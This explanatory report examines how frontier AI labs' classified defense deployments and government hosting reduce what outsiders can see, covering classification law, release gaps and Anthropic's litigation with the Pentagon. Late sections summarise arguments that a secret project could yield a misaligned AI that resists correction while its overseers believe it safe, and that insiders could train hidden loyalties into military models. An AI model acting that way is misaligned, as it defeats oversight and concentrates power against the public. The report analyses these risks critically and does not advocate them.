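# What outsiders lose sight of when AI labs take on defense work and move onto government sites

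## What outsiders can see of an AI company, and what classification changes

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Most of their customers are ordinary businesses and consumers. Since 2025 they have also taken on contracts with the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War in documents since September 2025), some for work on networks that hold secret information. Government testers examine new models but do not publish what they find, and companies plan to build data centers on land owned by the Department of Energy, which also owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

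Defense work and moves onto government sites bring private AI companies close to institutions with long practice in keeping secrets. How much outsiders stand to lose depends on how much they could see before, and they could see very little of some of the things people most want to know about.

### Who is looking, and at what

Observability is how much a given observer can learn about an AI effort's scale, capabilities, internal use, safety practice and plans. A claim that a lab is "opaque" means little until someone says which observer and which of these objects:

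- Computing scale: how many chips the lab has, and how it splits them between research and customers.
- Capabilities: what its best model can do, whether or not anyone can buy it.
- Internal deployment: how the company uses its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work.
- Safety practice: how it trains, tests and monitors models, and what it does when one misbehaves.
- Plans: what it means to build next, and how fast.

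The public (including journalists and independent researchers), rival companies, foreign states, the US government and the lab itself each see different things about an AI company. A foreign intelligence service, for example, can steal information that a journalist can only ask for. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and a US government staffer who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, but a competent spy service could have exploited either security failure.

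AI companies sometimes invite US officials to see a model early. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, government organizations were among the outside testers, and the company used the testers' results in its risk assessment before it announced the model. Rival companies rely heavily on rumor, which is often good. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck reports getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. Even a lab's own staff see only part of its work, since companies keep some projects hidden from most employees. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive.

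So the same move can leave some observers knowing less about a lab and others knowing more. Newspapers might stop covering a lab on a government site while officials learn more about it than they ever knew before.

### What a private lab shows by default

Anyone with a credit card can test a released model. Labs usually publish a system card with a major release, a document that reports the model's test results and known faults. The one for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. Researchers publish papers, and staff change jobs and talk about their work. Data centers are large enough to show up in satellite images and local permit records.

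Outsiders can learn a good deal about the scale of an AI company's computing from its financial disclosures. Anthropic had to disclose its finances in a prospectus in October 2026, only because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. It has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The prospectus also describes the company's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the document, finds that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means AI that improves AI. Outsiders cannot learn from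 the spending totals which model the money trained, or how many chips an unreleased model used last month.

AI labs voluntarily disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what model developers disclose, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the scorecard, which added questions that year and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the same information is missing across the industry: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and what effect that use has. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an account of the scorecard from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers raised the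 matter. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from second-to-last in 2023 to first in 2025, so companies can evidently disclose more if they want to.

Outsiders know least about internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should report about it, including what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, how many employees have access to them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders generally lack this information, though companies volunteer some details about internal use. Anthropic has said that staff using Mythos Preview reported becoming four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding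 agent, to monitor and debug a training run.

Outsiders can check hardly any of this. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models, but think it has little incentive to. California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which gives regulators a written record to hold them to later. That seems too optimistic, because regulators can use the record to catch a false statement only if the true facts reach somebody outside the company, and facts about internal deployment mostly don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers, too, know little about the systems companies use only internally, though it allows that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this matters even to people who care only about the products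 they can buy, because internal use is "upstream" of those products. If a lab's best model speeds up the lab's research, decisions that no outsider saw will have determined when the next public release comes and what it can do.

Some AI labs have recently begun giving outside assessors access that the public doesn't have. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk report in 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI went further in November and began hosting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in a secure environment on its own premises, under agreed rules about what they may publish and when. These assessors see far more than a journalist does, but the public learns only what the rules allow them to publish.

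### The release gap

A lab has usually had a model for a good while before announcing it, though outsiders tend to date the model from its announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and outsiders can see only the last by default. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the internal stage at "weeks or months". Buck gives two older examples, and two from 2026 come from the companies' own documents. One of these documents is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced the solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion.

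| Model | What the lab had | What outsiders got | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of the main training run, 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck |
| o1 (OpenAI) | An early version, "Q*", by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use from February 24, 2026 | System card, April 7, 2026, without general release | 6 weeks | Anthropic |
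| Unnamed model (OpenAI) | Training from August 28, 2026 | Announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof, September 8, 2026, without release | 11 days | OpenAI |

The gap seems to be closing fast, but the rows do not measure quite the same thing. Outsiders could use the model at the end of the wait in the first two cases, but could only read about it in the last two. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI described its new model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest released model. A month later it had still not released the new model, though it had published the results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers. Mathematicians could check many of the proofs by computer. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and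 estimated that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This is a lot of evidence about the model's mathematical ability, but it leaves outsiders guessing about other capabilities, such as hacking.

Buck guesses that joining a frontier lab would be about as informative as seeing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now, and AI company staff gave similar answers when Buck asked them. Buck hears the industry's gossip, so an ordinary newspaper reader is further behind. Buck also thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety practice, such as how companies train a model's character, where little is public even after a model's release.

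Competition now pushes labs to show what their models can do. Even without government involvement, that incentive could reverse once a model is good enough to speed up AI research, because selling it would give rivals the same tool. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed this point. Half of them expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Some thought companies would sell weakened versions and keep the full ones. Participants also named factors that work against secrecy, including the pressure to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Twenty interviews are too few to settle the question, but Buck similarly expects the gap between internal and public models to shrink for now, then grow if one company pulls clearly ahead.

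### How classification works

A private company protects its secrets with contracts, passwords and loyalty. An engineer who leaks them mostly risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but if the information is classified, the engineer risks prison.

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets three levels of classification, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Anyone who sees classified information must have a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background investigation, and must sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information agrees that their job requires it. Two cleared engineers at neighboring desks may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each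 other. The most sensitive material stays in secured rooms that officials have inspected and approved, and visitors must leave their phones outside.

Secret and Top Secret information is also kept on separate computer networks, and the strictest of these are air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks. A lab normally runs its model on servers it can monitor, so it can spot misuse or strange behavior and fix the model. When a customer runs the model on an air-gapped network, the logs stay there, and the lab has to send in cleared staff or rely on what the customer reports.

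The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 2 is for public information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified material, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Level 7 generally refers to more sensitive systems. When a company announces that its model runs at Impact Level 6 or 7, it means that a copy of the model now runs on a classified government network.

The copy is usually the same model everyone else can buy. The executive order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so a model a lab trained for the commercial market does not become secret just because an army staff uses it. The staff's questions and the model's answers may well be secret, and a version the company trained further on secret documents probably would be too.

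Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule about ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act of the same name, which is still in force, kept it. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has deliberately removed. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified without any official having to mark it, and the Department of Energy holds that this applies to private people's work as well. Courts have barely tested the claim. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to secret files, but the government dropped the case after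 similar material came out elsewhere. If the department is right, a lab that tests its own model with hard questions about bomb design could create classified information on an ordinary company server, even with no government contract and no official involved.

### Three degrees of hosting

A government-hosted lab is a frontier lab whose computers or staff are on a government site. What outsiders can see varies greatly from one such arrangement to another.

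The mildest case is a commercial tenancy. Suppose a company leases land at the Oak Ridge Reservation, an Energy Department site in Tennessee, and builds its own data center there to serve ordinary customers. The federal government owns the land, and guards may keep visitors away from the building, but the information inside belongs to the company and is not classified.

A secured enclave is a closed-off part of a company's operations that it runs for the government. In cloud computing, Amazon has operated data centers like this for US intelligence agencies since 2014, with cleared staff and no connection to the internet. The rest of Amazon has gone on as before. An AI lab's enclave would be a locked hall where cleared employees ran the lab's models on government data. The company could train its next model elsewhere, under no more secrecy than usual.

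Fully classified programs, such as nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, are at the far end. A contractor manages the laboratory, but the government decides who may work on the designs and whether anything about them is published. An AI program run this way would also train its model inside the classified system, and even the model's existence could be secret.

### Restraint that nobody can see

Much of the interest in observability comes from people who want companies or states to slow AI development together. Suppose a lab gains *b* if it and its rival both slow down, and loses *c* if it slows alone. If it puts the probability that the rival is really slowing at *p*, slowing is worthwhile only when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss is four times the gain, the lab has to be more than 80% sure. A rival's promise will rarely make it that sure, but a count of idle chips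 or the word of an inspector it trusts might. Without such evidence, outsiders can't tell a lab that has stopped from one that is cheating. Anthropic's position is conditional in this way. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will host outside evaluators by itself but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does.

Seeing more of one another's work can also make companies speed up. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. It set its new model to work on the ones still open, and a group of some 10,000 agents produced its Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The rumor was garbled. An Anthropic employee and a professor at New York University had solved a related problem about fluids without friction. Charnock and colleagues worry about the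 same reaction on a larger scale, and would have companies send some figures to regulators or auditors in confidence. If a company published figures showing that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to follow. Confidential reporting depends on a few outsiders who may look closely and are then free to tell competitors whether a company's restraint is real. In a classified program, the people who could look would hold clearances, and telling competitors could be a crime.

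## The labs' defense contracts and classified deployments so far

As far as outsiders can tell, no frontier lab yet runs a fully classified program. But since 2024, several have put copies of their models, some adapted for government users, on classified networks. The public has learned about these deployments from press releases, leaks and, above all, a lawsuit.

### From bans to contracts

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company deleted the words without an announcement. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its staff protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. It withdrew the promise in February 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, a news report from September 2026, recounts both changes. Outsiders could spot them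 by comparing the old and new wording, because the policies were public.

Anthropic reached classified networks through a partner. In November 2024 it announced with Amazon and Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to the military, that its model Claude would run in a classified environment at Impact Level 6. The companies described the uses only in general terms, such as processing large amounts of data. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support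 classified projects.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists from the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories could use it. Los Alamos later moved the machine onto a classified network. OpenAI said that the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war, and that its researchers with security clearances would review the uses and advise on safety. The public has not seen the contract or the results of any review, and the scientists' questions to the model are secret.

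The first large Pentagon awards came that summer. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), a July 14 press release from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out tasks over many steps, for various military missions. The Pentagon did not say what the companies would build or what limits they had set on its use. The public got the contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, only after The Intercept sued for them.

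The contracts are small by the labs' standards. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic's spending on research computing and infrastructure was nearly fifty times the $200 million contract ceiling. So the Pentagon was a prestigious customer with considerable legal power, but it was not paying for the development of frontier models.

### Two conditions and a deadline

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the military's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring system gave them, and the system could not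 block anything.

The lab, too, lost sight of how the military was using its model. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for unclassified work, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later testified that Anthropic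 had wanted officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The memo was public, but the labs' answers came out piecemeal.

xAI accepted first, as far as the public record shows. In a July letter to Hegseth asking for the terms of the labs' contracts, Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report of February 23 that the company had reached a deal to put its model Grok on classified systems. The next day Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. Alternatively, Hegseth warned, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the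 government compel companies to supply what it considers essential, and take Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

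OpenAI reportedly finalized its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The company published a defense of it on February 28, and says the signed contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits look very much like the ones Anthropic had asked for. The Pentagon may have accepted from OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, or OpenAI's wording may forbid only what is already illegal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The company and the Pentagon haven't released enough for outsiders to tell who is right. The government had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight" in the copy of the February 27 contract that The Intercept obtained.

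### The designation and the courts

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws. Section 3252 of the military procurement code allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly. That week the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

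Michael made the written case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. He also faulted Anthropic for quarreling with the Pentagon in the press, and for an executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. On March 4, two days after the memo's date, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

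Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law has its own route of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation on March 26, and struck them down on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing. By then the Pentagon's lawyers had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust the company, but Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a danger, and the government was still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive settings.

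On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the 2018 law, refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military procurement during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

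The two courts disagreed more about what counts as tampering than about how Claude works. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the September opinion. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority read the 2018 law to mean that "any person" who manipulates a product so that it might fail the government creates a risk, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

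The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. If that distinction holds, a lab may criticize the Pentagon in public as long as it accepts the contract terms. That is little reassurance to a company deciding how much to say about its defense work, since Michael's memo listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for distrusting it. In briefs to the San Francisco court, trade associations said their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would chill professional debate.

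On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided on November 20, and there has been no public sign of a settlement. For now, the Section 3252 designation is void, but the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it.

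The lawsuit revealed much more about a classified deployment than any announcement had. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, cannot access it afterward, and can change a deployed model only by training a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The appeals court's order of April 8, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), confirms that the Pentagon began using Claude in various military operations in 2024. None of this was legally secret, but neither side had much reason to describe it in detail before their dispute. The labs that signed have had no such dispute, and the public knows less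 about their arrangements.

### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified Impact Level 6 and 7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (xAI). Only some of them train frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing, and Nvidia is best known for chips, so the list doesn't show how many models now run on those networks. Reflection, a startup, had not released any model to the public when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July.

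The Pentagon named the companies, the network levels and some general purposes, such as helping soldiers make decisions in complex operations. The only term it disclosed was that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". It did not publish the contracts or say whether all eight companies had signed the same text, and it gave no details of safeguards or testing.

The Pentagon reported that more than 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the five months before May 1. That works out at roughly one to three prompts per person per week. The figures probably describe use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, because it opened at about the start of that period. The Pentagon has released no comparable count for its classified networks.

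Even the unclassified figures are hard to interpret. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes interviews with officials who use GenAI.mil. One complained that they couldn't build agents on it, and said they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. Yet the Pentagon had counted a six-figure number of agents in May, and in July it was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. Perhaps the official had more ambitious agents in mind, or lacked access that others had. The Pentagon's total can't settle this because it doesn't show what the agents do or how often anyone uses them.

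Meanwhile the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other companies' models. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180-day period in the March order had ended at the start of September. Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. This is the Pentagon's own account, given during a lawsuit, and it released no test results to support it. Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced since then that the move is complete.

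The government was not united behind the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. In April, according to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is itself part of the Department of Defense, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was still divided over the company in September, when a Pentagon official restated the ban after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

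The table gives the dates of agreements and announcements because the Pentagon has not said when each model went live. Michael's remarks show that the military was using ChatGPT and Grok on Maven by September. For the other companies on the May list, little is public beyond the fact that each has an agreement.

| Company | Classified deployment | Date | Published terms | Unpublished terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
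| Anthropic | Claude on defense and intelligence networks, through Palantir and other partners | From 2024; about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work moved to other models by September 10, 2026 | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Full contracts with partners; list of military uses |
| OpenAI (Energy Department) | Reasoning model on Venado at Los Alamos | Announced January 2025 | General purposes; review of uses by cleared OpenAI staff | Contract; results of the reviews |
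| OpenAI (Pentagon) | Models on classified networks, including ChatGPT on Maven | February 27 and May 1, 2026 | "Lawful operational use"; three uses that OpenAI says the contract rules out | Full text, including the oversight section; any changes between February and May |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok on classified networks, including Maven | February and May 1, 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | All other terms; any changes between February and May |
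| Google | Unspecified technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 | May 1, 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | All other terms |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Unspecified technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 | May 1, 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | All other terms |
| Reflection | Unspecified technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7; no public model as of July 2026 | May 1, 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | All other terms; the Pentagon's reasons for choosing the company |

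## The case that partnership brings state secrecy into the labs

Copies of commercial models now run on classified networks, but the companies still develop those models on their own premises and mostly under their own rules. Some critics fear that as labs grow closer to the government, they will start treating their research as a state secret, just when their models become powerful enough that the public most needs to know about them. Others object to the secrecy that military contracts have already brought.

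### A secret that suits the White House

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out the fear about secret research in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before 2030, and that for some months only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know about it.

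The leaders would have reasons to keep a breakthrough quiet. News of it could cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder, or lead the government to shut the project down. Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, as a precedent. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding. Secrecy would also be easier than it used to be, because far fewer people need to know about a project once AI does most of the research. In 2018, by contrast, Google employees leaked word of two sensitive projects, the drone-footage work for the Pentagon and a censored search engine for China.

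Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. That roughly fits GPT-4 and o1, but the two gaps from 2026 were much shorter. Those shorter gaps are some evidence against him, because they show how much companies like to boast about unreleased models. But his forecast is about a later stage, when a company has an AI that can automate its research and has more to lose by talking about it.

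Kokotajlo argues that such a company would tell the government about its project to protect itself from whistleblowers. If the president knows nothing and an employee raises the alarm, the White House may get scared and shut the project down. But if the company's leaders have already asked the president to help them keep China from getting the technology, his first thought about the same employee will be "Traitor!" The White House could then help discredit the employee, and Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

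A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Should the AI side with the company or the government if the two come into conflict? Should the company fund a redesign that would make the model weaker but let engineers read its thoughts, when it probably isn't thinking anything bad? May the security team use the AI to identify employees who leak? The officials would lack the expertise to judge the answers, and would hesitate to consult many experts because any of them might leak.

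An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Engineers can usually notice and fix this, but some misaligned systems would try to stop them. If such a system were more capable than its overseers, a single failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would most likely end with a misaligned superhuman AI that its overseers believe is safe. The percentages he gives for the possible outcomes in a footnote add up to 95, and some of their labels don't match his list, so they are too unreliable to use.

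A small group won't necessarily get the answer wrong. Some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They investigated in secret, concluded that it would not, and were right. But they could calculate the answer from known physics. Kokotajlo expects the arguments inside an AGI project to involve more speculation, and outside critics are more useful when nobody can calculate the answer.

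### Power without accomplices

Even an AI that does exactly what it is told would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it. Kokotajlo fears that they could use that power to take over the US government, or give in to smaller temptations. For example, an executive who had made reckless decisions might ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, that check would disappear. A head of government might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a lab might train a hidden loyalty into models that the military later uses. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone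 else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Secrecy makes it much easier to hide a model's loyalties or keep a capability exclusive, because outsiders can't test a model they can't reach or demand a share in a capability they have never heard of. A partnership with the military could make a hidden loyalty more dangerous by putting the model in charge of important tasks. But it also gives the military, which has its own testers, a reason to look for one. The Pentagon has signed agreements with several competing labs, which makes it harder for any one of them to become indispensable.

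### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

The accountability argument does not depend on forecasts about superhuman AI. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the release of the Pentagon's contracts, told the outlet that the public "deserves insight" into how the Pentagon uses AI and under what limits. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made a similar complaint about the government's unpublished process for reviewing new models. If companies or governments were using models with harmful capabilities, Ibrahim said, "we wouldn't know".

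In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West, two of Ibrahim's colleagues, trace the problem to the question of how safe is safe enough, which engineers can't answer by themselves. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, even for military systems, often in "opaque and unaccountable" ways. In its 2025 contracts, the Pentagon asks the labs to forecast the risks of their own future models, which Khlaaf told The Intercept is a conflict of interest.

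Kokotajlo would probably agree with much of that, but Khlaaf and Myers West would not agree with much of what he says. They call "existential" risks from AI speculative, and think AI companies and safety organizations use them, along with talk of an arms race with China, to take safety decisions away from the public. So a reader can reject everything Kokotajlo expects about AGI and still want to know what limits the Pentagon has accepted.

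Armies have always kept operations secret, however, and a democracy can leave oversight to elected representatives and inspectors with clearances. Anyone making the accountability argument therefore has to show either that these people aren't overseeing the work or that the government could publish more without helping an enemy. The second seems easy to show for a contract term such as a ban on domestic surveillance, but harder for the details of how a targeting system works.

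### How a partnership could make a lab secretive

These arguments don't distinguish between legal duty, the commercial incentive to please a secretive customer, and a shared interest in avoiding scrutiny, though each would keep different people quiet about different things.

Secrecy required by law is the strictest kind. According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained, all four labs that signed in 2025 may receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, they brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. If a lab delayed a model because of something its cleared staff heard in a secret briefing, it could announce the delay but not explain it. Military secrets could therefore affect ordinary product decisions, but the legal duty is narrow because it covers the government's information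 and not the lab's. Employees without clearances never hear the secrets, and those with clearances can still discuss the company's own models as far as the company lets them. The law could hide a whole training program only if the lab did the training for the government or under its control.

A lab that wants the next contract may keep quiet even where no law requires secrecy. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agencies' records. One document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed these words and that it rejected them. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told the reporters hours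 later to disregard this, and finally said that it was not the final version. By September 8 neither side had produced the final version. In the contract of February 27, the government blacked out all the text under the heading where the phrase had appeared in the other document.

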